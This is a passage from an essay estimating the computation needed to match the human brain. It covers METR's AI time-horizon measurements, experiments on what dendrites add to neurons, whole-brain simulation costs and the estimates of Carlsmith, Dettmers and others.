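Such machines already do a good deal of that work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence that public models are quickly getting better at work that bears on AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the updated tests include tasks that would take people far longer. These models run on conventional digital chips, and their units have no dendrites, NMDA receptors or chemistry.

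The horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A reported horizon of ten hours could be as short as about 4 hours or as long as 23. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance also drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. But even a horizon of an hour would show that some skilled intellectual work doesn't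 require living neurons.

Models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding success, which is difficult when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This is a more ordinary explanation for the failures than a limit of silicon, which a defender of medium dependence might propose, and it would apply equally if the models ran on living tissue.

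Time horizons don't measure consciousness, understanding, energy use or computation. A model with a long horizon might use far more energy and computation than a person's brain would on the same task. Time horizons also can't show whether a brain could manage with simpler neurons, because a model may do a task by a different method, as the counter does with the tones.

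## Experiments on what dendrites add to a neuron's function

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked in a discussion of the 2021 experiment what it means to call a biological neuron more powerful than an artificial one. If it means only that simulating the neuron takes more computation, then a falling leaf is more powerful than a laptop, because predicting exactly where the leaf will land takes an enormous amount of calculation, even though nobody can use a leaf to add two numbers. A neuron may be different because it could act as an AND gate, an OR gate or something more complicated, depending on the strengths of its synapses. That would make it a small general-purpose computer.

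The 2021 result is only weak evidence about whether neurons are small computers or are more like leaves. If a single artificial unit had been enough to copy the cell, the cell would have had little room for hidden abilities. But people who hold either view would expect copying to take a deep network, because most things in biology are hard to simulate. Suppose the chance of needing a deep network is 95% if neurons are small computers and 80% if they are like leaves. Someone who started at even odds should move to only 54% confidence that neurons are small computers.

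Better evidence would come from changing a neuron's synaptic weights to see whether it can learn different jobs, or from giving dendritic and simple units the same task with the same resources. The most direct test would be to block the dendritic events in a living animal and see what the animal can no longer do. Even if all these experiments showed that dendrites add to a neuron's function, the neuron's job could still take little computation, as with Thompson's circuit.

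### Responding to one input but not both

Exclusive or (XOR) is a standard test of what a unit can compute. The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A unit that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ can't compute XOR. The threshold must be at least 0 so that the unit doesn't fire without input, and the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ so that it fires for either input alone. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the unit fires for both inputs together. Early perceptrons had this limitation, and *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts that people long thought XOR required a more complex structure than a single neuron.

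*Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) describes some of the first electrode recordings from the dendrites of human cortical neurons, published by Albert Gidon and colleagues in 2020. Gidon's group recorded from the cell body and apical dendrite of layer 2/3 pyramidal cells at the same time and found a new kind of calcium spike. The spike was largest when the input just reached threshold, and it shrank as the input grew stronger.

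Gidon's team then built this spike into a compartmental model. Either of two inputs to the apical dendrite triggered a calcium spike, but the two together were too strong and produced almost none, which amounts to an XOR operation. The recordings showed that the response shrinks with strong input, but the XOR result came from the simulation. According to Shapira and colleagues, the cell body in the same model behaved like an OR gate, while the basal and tuft dendrites behaved like AND gates because of their NMDA spikes.

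Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested the idea with less tidy input. They took the spike from Gidon's model, in which its strength depends on the dendrite's voltage V when the spike begins:

K = e^(−(V + 36) / 11.7)

The threshold for a dendritic spike is −36 millivolts. A spike that starts 10 millivolts above the threshold has 43% of full strength, and one that starts 20 millivolts above has 18%. In simulations of human cells with each synapse firing at random times, one group of synapses made the cell spike, but two groups together held the voltage so high that both the dendrite and the cell body stopped spiking, which is an XOR pattern. Three of the set-ups were run 20 times each at two input rates, and the pattern appeared in 18 to 20 of the 20 runs in every case.

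The pattern disappeared when all the synapses fired once at the same moment, because such a short pulse couldn't keep the voltage up. The timing of the input mattered much more than its location on the dendrites. Li, Sun and Zang say their explanation still needs testing in real neurons. Their model also had no inhibitory synapses, which a living cell could use to keep its voltage out of this range.

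The function itself takes very little computation. Two artificial units that replace negative sums with zero can do it:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

That is five operations, and an ordinary processor can compute XOR for 64 pairs of bits with a single instruction. The human calcium spike is good evidence that a dendrite can do something a point neuron can't, but only reproducing the spike's exact time course takes much computation.

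Most other jobs that researchers have proposed for dendrites are similar. *Local processors*, a review from October 2026, lists sequence prediction, coincidence detection and logic gates. Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi (2023), in *Dendrites and Efficiency*, describe a more elaborate case from vision. Jin and colleagues used photographs of natural scenes to work out how a neuron should combine signals from inside and outside its patch of the visual field to judge whether the patch contains an object's edge. A simulated dendrite with NMDA receptors came close to the ideal rule when signals from inside the patch arrived far from the cell body and signals from outside it arrived nearer. The rule is a smooth S-shaped curve that a program can evaluate in a few dozen operations.

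### Image tasks for a single branching neuron

A real neuron has many branches, so it could perform a long series of such steps. To test what this adds, Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, built an artificial network in the shape of a dendritic tree. For a picture of 1,024 pixels, each of the first 512 units combines two pixels, each of the next 256 combines two of those results, and so on down to one output. Every unit takes a weighted sum and multiplies it by 0.01 if it is negative. A tree for n pixels has 2n − 1 weights, so this one has 2,047.

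They tested the tree on seven two-class tasks, so guessing scores 50%. From each set of images, they chose the two classes that a linear classifier (a single weighted sum with a threshold) separated least accurately. They also fed the same image to several trees attached to one cell body, as if each incoming axon made several synapses. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with two hidden units per tree, which have almost the same number of weights as the trees.

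| Task (% correct) | Linear classifier | 1 tree | 2 hidden units | 32 trees | 64 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 or 5 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Letter E or H | 58.2 | 85.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 67.5 | 79.0 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| House number 5 or 6 | 51.9 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Cat or dog | 52.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 56.5 |

The single tree clearly beat the linear classifier on six of the seven tasks, but this comparison probably exaggerates what the branches add. Two hidden units are only a little more flexible than one weighted sum, yet they raised the score on E and H from 58% to 98%, which suggests that the linear classifier was a poor fit. Each trial used a tenth of the training images, which is about 1,000 for the 3s and 5s, and linear classifiers of this type do badly when they have about as many weights as examples.

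An ordinary network with two hidden units and an output unit did better than the tree on five tasks and about as well on the other two. By this measure, a neuron with a thousand nonlinear steps in its dendrites is equivalent to at most three point neurons. Running the tree takes about 4,000 operations per picture, only twice as many as a weighted sum of the same pixels.

With 32 trees, the neuron roughly matched an ordinary network of the same size on most tasks, though it did much worse on house numbers. But 32 trees require 32 synapses from every input, and Jones and Kording cite about four in real tissue. They also allowed negative weights between successive parts of the tree, which the electrical resistance of a real dendrite can't provide. The trees generally did worse when the pixels were shuffled, so some of their success depended on neighbouring pixels arriving on neighbouring branches.

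### Networks of units with dendrites

An ability that helps a single neuron may add little in a network, where other neurons can supply it. Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, compared dendritic networks with ordinary ones. In the dendritic networks, the first layer consists of dendrites, each of which reads 16 pixels and sends its output to only one cell body in the second layer. In the ordinary networks, every first-layer unit reads all the pixels and feeds every second-layer unit.

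This makes a big difference to the number of parameters. The ordinary network that was most accurate on pictures of clothing had 2,048 units in its first layer and 512 in its second, for a total of about 2.7 million parameters. A dendritic network with the same number of units has

2,048 × 17 + 2,048 + 512 + 5,130 = 42,506.

The first term covers 16 weights and a threshold for each dendrite, and the last covers the output layer.

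| Image set (% correct, best network) | Ordinary units | Dendrites, 16 nearby pixels each | Dendrites, all pixels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Clothing | 89.3 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| Japanese characters | 91.6 | 91.9 | 90.6 |
| Letters and digits | 83.4 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Small colour photographs | 49.1 | 57.0 | 60.1 |

Accuracy hardly differed except on the photographs, where 57% is still poor by the standards of convolutional networks. But the networks differed much more in size. Chavlis and Poirazi report that networks whose dendrites had 16 inputs each needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters to match the best ordinary networks. If real dendrites work like this, they reduce the resources the brain needs to perform its function.

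Much of the reduction in parameters comes from leaving out connections, which doesn't require dendrites. Randomly wired sparse networks did nearly as well when they sampled the pixels in the same way, although the tree-shaped wiring still did slightly better. Having fewer parameters didn't reduce computation in practice, because the software stored the missing connections as zeros and had to reset them to zero after every training step, which added operations.

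The claim that dendrites make a network more resistant to noise also needs some care. With the heaviest noise, the dendritic network that read nearby pixels scored 66.3% on the clothing pictures and the ordinary one 64.2%. With the lightest noise, the ordinary network was slightly ahead. The dendritic network's advantage looks large only in an efficiency score that adjusts accuracy downward for more parameters or longer training. Its advantage was much clearer in a test of sequential learning, where each batch of training images contained only one type of clothing. The dendritic network reached 59.7% and the ordinary one 28.5%.

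Poirazi also worked on *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, which isolates the effect of the nonlinear step in each dendrite. The team replaced the units of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with neurons that have dendrites, and trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. If each neuron has K dendrites, a layer with the same number of weights and operations can have only 1/√K times as many neurons. Accuracy stayed about the same down to a quarter of the original number of neurons, or 16 dendrites per neuron. This pattern held when the team removed 85% of the weights.

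A neuron with 16 dendrites did the same work as four ordinary units and took as much computation as the four. Some older results seemed more impressive. Makarov and colleagues describe a model in which nonlinear dendrites, together with the freedom to form new connections, raised a neuron's storage capacity about tenfold. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* attributes most of the gain in such models to their sparse connections and to small dendrites being less likely to duplicate one another's work.

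But extra units don't always make up for missing dendrites. *Avoiding Catastrophe* compares networks that learn several tasks by trial and error, where a change that helps with one task can spoil another. A network with active dendrites and few units active at a time did far better than an ordinary one with 500,000 more parameters. The ordinary network's problem was this interference between tasks, which more hidden units can't fix. This is good evidence that dendrite-like structure can be useful.

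The dendrites in all these networks are much simpler than real ones, with no NMDA receptors, slow currents or spike timing. *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation*, from September 2026, points out that deep networks of biophysically detailed neurons remain largely unexplored, partly because realistic dendrites take so much computation to simulate. Detailed dendrites might therefore have advantages that these comparisons miss.

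### Dendrites and the choice of which synapses to change

Dendrites may matter most for learning. To improve at a task, a neuron has to change the right synapses out of thousands, which requires some signal about how much each one contributed to the result (the credit assignment problem). A point neuron has only one voltage, so it can't easily separate its input from information about how it should change. In a pyramidal cell, the apical dendrites are far enough from the cell body to carry that information separately.

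In one family of theories, bursts, which are several spikes in rapid succession, play this role. Feedback from other brain areas arrives at the apical dendrites and makes a spike more likely to turn into a burst. Synapses active just before a burst strengthen, and those active before a single spike weaken. In simulations, networks that learn by such a rule can classify complex images with high accuracy. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* uses a related method, in which dendritic signals guide learning, to train networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells to recognise handwritten digits.

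Direct evidence from animals has been scarce. *Thalamocortical bursts encode reward contingencies and drive associative learning*, published in August 2026, connects bursts to learning in behaving animals. These bursts come from neurons that run from the thalamus to the cortex, so the finding is stronger evidence that bursts act as learning signals than that a pyramidal cell's own dendrites produce those signals.

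In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) asked what a single realistic neuron can learn. They simulated a mouse layer 2/3 pyramidal cell with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses placed at random. The cell had to spike for a green triangle or an orange square but stay silent for a green square or an orange triangle. As with XOR, no weighted sum of the features gives the right answers.

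They first wrote equations for the exact effect of each synapse's weight on the voltage at every point in the cell. Solving these equations for 1,000 synapses takes very roughly 1,000 times as much computation as simulating the cell. A real synapse couldn't use them either, because it has no access to the voltage in distant branches. But two local quantities turned out to predict about 90% of the variation in a synapse's influence on an output spike. One was how long before the spike the synapse had been active, and the other was the voltage in the nearby dendrite at the time of the spike. This gave the rule

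change in weight = −α × E × K(Δt, V)

which they applied to every input that a synapse had recently received. Here Δt is the time since the input, V is the local voltage and K is a fixed curve fitted to the simulations. α sets the speed of learning. E is the neuron's average error on that pattern, with a negative sign if the neuron should have spiked.

After training, the dendritic cell was right 81% of the time, while a point neuron with the same synapses was right 53% of the time, which is about chance. When Bicknell and Häusser removed the local voltage from the learning rule, the dendritic cell's accuracy fell to 56%. The dendrites therefore helped only because the learning rule used their local voltage. This experiment comes closest to passing the test for a small computer, since the cell learned several random versions of the task by changing only its weights.

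However, the cell didn't need the NMDA mechanism that made the 2021 neuron hard to copy. A version whose NMDA receptors didn't depend on voltage still scored 78%, because signals in a plain branching cable interact to some extent. The full version handled noise better and could learn with synapse placements where the simpler version failed.

Input timing made an even bigger difference. On a harder task with 49 combinations of features, precisely timed bursts brought all three models, including the point neuron, to about 90%. The dendrites became useful again when Bicknell and Häusser shortened the stimulus until timing alone was no longer enough.

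The simulation supplied the error signal E, and it is unclear where a real brain would get it. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* (2025) describes a more realistic learning rule for a neuron in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. Each synapse changes according to its own calcium level and the presence or absence of dopamine. The simulated neuron solved the same kind of task, at first with the synapses for each feature already grouped on the dendrite.

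A surrogate model such as the 2021 network misses all of this, because it copies a cell whose weights never change. It also predicts the voltage only at the cell body, while Bicknell and Häusser's rule needs the voltage at every synapse. A copy that could learn along with the cell would have to take the weights as additional inputs and predict hundreds of local voltages. This could take much more computation than the published figures, and apparently nobody has measured how much.

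The functional cost of learning could still be modest. Once the local voltages are known, applying the rule takes about 10,000 operations per output spike, assuming each of the 1,000 synapses has received one recent input and each update takes ten operations. Engineers usually assign credit by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error and takes about twice as many operations as running the network forwards. If dendritic signals do only what backpropagation does, a machine could replace them using about three times the computation it needs without learning. But people learn many things from far fewer examples than artificial networks need. If dendrites are part of the reason, backpropagation isn't a full replacement, and its operation count is a poor guide to the functional cost of dendrites.

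### Spike rates, network size and wiring

Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that dendrites in rat cortex produce spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies do. Much dendritic activity therefore never appears in the neuron's output. But a dendritic spike can affect the rest of the brain only by changing the output or the synapses, and the 2021 network already had to reproduce any effect on the output. Ten extra spikes a second also add little computation to a model that handles thousands of synapses. The high rate is a better argument for a role in learning, which can use spikes that never reach the cell body.

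These spikes may not be very independent either. Makarov and colleagues note that isolated dendritic events seem to be much rarer in living animals than brain-slice experiments suggested. They also cite a model in which pyramidal cells have substantially fewer functional subunits than branches. Both findings make it less likely that a neuron performs a separate calculation in every branch.

In theory, a few complex neurons can replace a great many simple ones. Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2012), in *On the trade-off between single-neuron complexity and network size*, proved that any network in which signals travel only forwards, however large and deep, has an exact equivalent with two layers and only 2n neurons, where n is the number of output neurons. Two neurons could therefore replace a network of a million neurons with one output. But the proof puts almost no limit on how complicated the two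 neurons may be, so running them could take as much computation as running the million. We can't judge how much computation a network needs from its number of neurons without also knowing what each neuron can do.

The brain's energy use is a more concrete reason to think dendrites are useful. Pumping ions across so much membrane takes a lot of energy, and natural selection would tend to remove active dendrites if they brought no benefit. However, the benefit could be in wiring. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. In a computer, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

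A simple model shows how dendrites help. Take a layer of D point neurons, with D² synapses in total. With K dendrites per neuron, D/√K neurons can have the same number of synapses, but each incoming axon has to reach D√K of them. The shortest branching wire that connects m random points in a volume grows as m^(2/3), so the total length is proportional to

(D/√K) × (D√K)^(2/3) = D^(5/3) × K^(−1/6).

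With 16 dendrites per neuron, the layer needs 37% less of this wiring and a quarter as many long-range axons, while the number of synaptic operations stays the same. Evolution could therefore have favoured complex dendrites because they save space and energy, even if simple neurons could do the same work with no more computation.

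## Estimates of the whole brain's cost at different levels of detail

Even if dendrites mainly reduce the amount of wiring the brain needs, an estimate of the whole brain's computation depends on how much of their behaviour is reproduced. That choice changes the total far more than uncertainty about the number of neurons or synapses does. For the same 100 billion cells, the estimate can be 10¹⁵ or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

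### One cell's cost times a hundred billion

The simplest method is to count the operations in a model of one neuron and multiply by 10¹¹, a round figure for the number of neurons. For two standard models, Carlsmith uses counts that the computational neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published in 2004. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 to 13 FLOP per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which simulates the ion currents that produce a spike but treats the cell as a single compartment, takes 1,200. The figures for Branch-ELM and the 2021 network come from the earlier operation counts.

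| Model of each cell | FLOP/s per cell | Total for 10¹¹ cells | Total if the program skips silent synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ |
| Branch-ELM | 3.7 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2021 network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ |

The integrate-and-fire total is higher in the last column because that column includes the work of summing incoming spikes. Izhikevich's count covers only the cell's own equation, with the incoming current taken as given.

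This difference in what is counted explains much of the gap between the rows. Branch-ELM appears to need 3,700 times as much compute as an integrate-and-fire neuron, but it needs only 14 times as much as a point neuron whose program reads all 1,278 synapses every millisecond (2.6 × 10⁶ FLOP/s). The Hodgkin-Huxley model needs a lot of compute even though it has no dendrites, because it must take short time steps to trace the shape of each spike. That shape makes little difference to the next neuron.

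Multiplying by 10¹¹ also treats every cell as a large pyramidal cell, but most neurons are much smaller. About 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have around four dendrites and 15 synapses each, according to Dettmers. The cortex has only about 16 billion neurons, according to the breakdown that *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses to simulate the whole brain. If only cortical neurons need the 2021 network, the total falls from 2 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. With Branch-ELM for the cortex and no computation for silent synapses, it falls to about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, some 30,000 times less than the largest total in the table.

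Purkinje cells, also in the cerebellum, would instead raise the estimate. Dettmers counts about 100 million of them, with 100,000 synapses each. If the compute needed to copy a cell grew in proportion to its number of inputs, copying them all with networks like the one from 2021 would take 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, half the figure for the entire cortex. The table also leaves out learning and the slower chemical signals that spread between cells, so even its largest total isn't a strict upper limit on what a faithful copy would need.

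### From spiking neurons down to single molecules

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, estimated in 2008 what a computer would need to emulate a brain at various levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures from their work:

| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Each neuron's spikes | 10¹⁸ |
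| The metabolome (the small molecules that take part in a cell's chemistry) | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

These estimates all describe the same brain doing the same things, so their range of 28 powers of ten reflects how much detail is simulated, not disagreement about how hard the brain's work is. They are simulation costs, which have no natural ceiling because one can always add another layer of physics. Attendees at a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spikes and the metabolome, but they were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

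Carlsmith thinks the figures are very rough. The one for spikes doesn't fit the method behind the others. That method would multiply 10¹⁵ units (about the number of synapses) by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps per second to give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Both the original spike figure and this recalculated one are at least 500 times the integrate-and-fire total with silent synapses skipped, although that total also describes a network of spiking neurons. The difference comes mostly from updating every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike arrives.

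Large simulations now provide some measured costs. In November 2025 a team led by Rin Kuriyama and Kaaya Akira of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation*, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments, and the machine took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, GeekWire (2025) reports. Feng and colleagues give the speed of the run as about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If both figures describe the same run, the cost of one neuron in real time would be

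7 × 10¹⁵ × 32 / (9 × 10⁶) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

This is close to the rough count of 1.5 × 10¹⁰ for the compartmental model that the 2021 network copied, and to the computation the network itself needs. For 86 billion neurons, it comes to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At the same speed per neuron, Fugaku would need three and a half days to simulate one second of a human brain's activity.

Even that wouldn't include everything the 2021 experiment was about. According to Neulite, the site for the team's simulation software, the neurons follow a "perisomatic" model, which puts the voltage-dependent channels near the cell body and leaves the dendrites passive. The simulation also had no learning. Team member Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a model can run at this scale and still be incomplete or inaccurate.

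Some modellers mix levels of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a model of a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons that prevent odd behaviour at the edges. If a detailed neuron takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and a point neuron takes 10⁴ FLOP/s, the point neurons account for about a millionth of the computation. The total for a whole brain modelled this way would depend almost entirely on how many neurons had to be modelled in detail.

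At the simple end of the scale, Feng and colleagues simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain as integrate-and-fire units, with 100 trillion synapses, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The run sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the 18,432 processing nodes. Fugaku reached less than 2% of its peak. LineShine was limited mainly by fetching synapses from scattered places in memory and passing small messages between processors, averaging 357 bytes, rather than by arithmetic.

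Feng and colleagues avoided storing the synapses because doing so would have taken too much memory. Their program instead regenerates a neuron's connections from a random seed whenever the neuron fires. Izhikevich had done something similar in an earlier brain simulation because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to hold the weights. This method works only because the weights are random and never change. A simulation of a brain that had learned anything would have to store what it had learned, so these simulations provide little evidence about the computing resources needed to simulate a brain that can perform tasks.

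### Carlsmith's budget for spikes and synapses

Carlsmith wanted to estimate how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks, and started with the signals passed between cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes pass through synapses each second.

These estimates depend heavily on the firing rate, and many older ones assumed about 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers the low range, mainly because spikes use energy. One study estimated from the energy supply that cortical neurons average 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings tend to give higher rates, but they may miss the many neurons that rarely fire.

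The cheapest way to handle a spike is to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP. There is no need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Carlsmith guesses that numbers of 8 bits would be precise enough, since most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are of a few bits, and ordinary FLOP counts assume 32. For a higher figure, Carlsmith allows 100 FLOP per spike. That covers an estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's current rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, with a margin for whatever else might matter. The budget is therefore

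10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. The number of operations per second would be that figure multiplied by the number of operations per update. Carlsmith assumes that a good program can skip silent synapses, and regards the inefficiency of current software as an engineering problem.

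A simulation must also compute when each neuron fires. Each neuron has a thousand or more synapses, but a synapse receives a spike once a second or less, while a neuron model typically updates its voltage at least 1,000 times a second. The number of voltage updates is therefore roughly equal to the number of spikes arriving at synapses. Modeling dendrites in detail adds computation to every voltage update, so dendrites can account for most of the total.

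### How much dendrites can add to the budget

Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the report, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add only modestly to the estimate. Much of what dendrites do is add up groups of inputs and apply a nonlinear function to each sum. A dendrite is a branching tree, and joining 1,000 inputs in a tree takes at most 999 junctions, so the number of nonlinear steps can't exceed the number of inputs.

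Carlsmith's example is a neuron with 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP for an addition and 10 for a nonlinear function. A point neuron takes

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP.

Splitting the inputs among 10 dendritic subunits, whose outputs the cell body then combines, takes

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP.

The dendrites add only 11% to the point neuron's FLOP, but they let the neuron compute things that a point neuron can't. Each further subunit adds 11 FLOP. The maximum addition, with as many subunits as inputs, is 11,000 FLOP, or about eleven times what the point neuron needs. This maximum would be lower with a nonlinear function that needs fewer operations, such as replacing negative sums with zero.

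The argument depends on the dendrites' tree structure. If every subunit received every input, as in a fully connected artificial network, the computation required would grow much faster. Electrical spikes that travel back into the dendrites also violate this structure, because they make a branch's response depend on activity elsewhere in the cell. Several experts found the argument attractive, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical. He also doubted that the usual compartmental models capture everything a neuron does. If they don't, counting the operations in a simplified version of one would be weak evidence of how much computation is needed to replicate a neuron.

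Carlsmith points out a more practical limit, which is that the cap compares two programs that process all 1,000 inputs at every step, while the budget counts only spikes. With 1,000 inputs each firing once a second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average. Adding its weight and applying the cell's nonlinear function takes 11 FLOP. Recomputing 100 subunits every millisecond adds 1,100 FLOP, which raises the total about a hundredfold. In a program that processes every input at every step, the same 100 subunits would only about double the compute. A program might avoid this by recomputing only the subunits whose input has changed, but slow NMDA currents keep a branch's state changing long after a spike.

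The small copies of the 2021 cell came later and fit both calculations fairly well. Branch-ELM takes 14 times as many operations as a point neuron, which is near the cap, and about 200 times as many when both programs skip the silent inputs. The 2021 network takes nearly 8,000 times as many operations as a point neuron that reads every input, mostly because of its design.

Carlsmith considered the 2020 version of the experiment, before its journal publication. From the team's code, Carlsmith estimated that the network would need 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, which Beniaguev thought looked about right, and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith saw this as interesting but not strong evidence for very high estimates, because it came from a single unpublished study and the network had to predict both voltage and individual spikes very precisely. Carlsmith also noted that Beniaguev's team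 expected that a smaller network might do, which has turned out to be the important reservation.

Carlsmith also thought the number could be too low, if what the brain does depends on finer timing or more cellular detail. But a neuron may not be able to do everything that the large network needed to predict it can do, just as Kokotajlo's falling leaf can't do a laptop's work. A better test, which the team had proposed, would be to teach a real layer 5 cell a task that the network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that a single cell could do this.

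Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the probability of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%. The total from the 2021 network exceeds 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith is a philosopher who acknowledges not being a neuroscientist, and these judgments rely on the experts consulted and on a preference for simple models that have had some success.

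### Checks from small circuits and from physics

The best evidence about how much detail a function requires comes from circuits whose function is known. In crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce the rhythms that drive its muscles. Single-compartment models reproduce these rhythms well. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm, so reproducing the function doesn't require one exact set of values. However, Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that the circuit's biophysics also helps it change smoothly between rhythms, which most models fail to capture.

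In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the brain. Carlsmith estimates that networks trained to imitate individual neurons in detail take 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. The retina sends its output through about a million cells, so imitating each one separately would take at least 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Part of this gap is a real saving, because neighbouring cells could share much of the computation. The rest may reflect things the retina does that Moravec left out. Carlsmith gives little weight to either figure as a guide to the whole brain, because the retina is an unusual part of it.

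Physics sets a different kind of upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Sandberg calculated that the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can therefore perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. If the brain did the equivalent of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and each FLOP on an 8-bit number erased eight bits, it would be working at about 80% of the physical limit. But a typical cortical spike uses at least ten billion times the thermal energy scale that sets Landauer's limit, so it is hard to believe that the largest total in the table measures useful computation. This isn't proof, because a physical process can take a lot of computation to simulate without erasing any information, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight either.

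### What Dettmers, Kokotajlo and Byrnes concluded

In 2015, Dettmers estimated 10²¹ FLOP/s by treating each neuron as a small convolutional network. The filters covered the cell's dendrites, their branches and five time steps, which gave sizes of 3 × 4 × 5 for a granule cell and 10 × 1,000 × 5 for a Purkinje cell. Nearly all the total came from the cerebellum. If Byrnes is right that the cerebellum is mainly a workaround for slow neurons, a computer would have little use for most of this computation.

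Dettmers regarded 10²¹ FLOP/s as a lower bound, because it left out proteins, genes and learning. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran practical programs at about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so speed would have to double 21 times to reach that bound. Depending on how fast hardware improved, that would happen in 2037, 2053 or 2078. Dettmers thought a date after 2100 quite possible, and therefore doubted that there would be a singularity this century.

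The forecast about hardware has held up reasonably well. The whole-brain run on LineShine sustained about 40 times the speed that Dettmers gave for practical programs in 2015. The programs differ, but this corresponds to a doubling every two years or so. The link from hardware to AI has done much worse. Models on ordinary chips now complete work that takes skilled people hours, as METR's tests show, and they don't need anything like 10²¹ FLOP/s. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). With 10¹¹ active parameters and 100 tokens a second, that is

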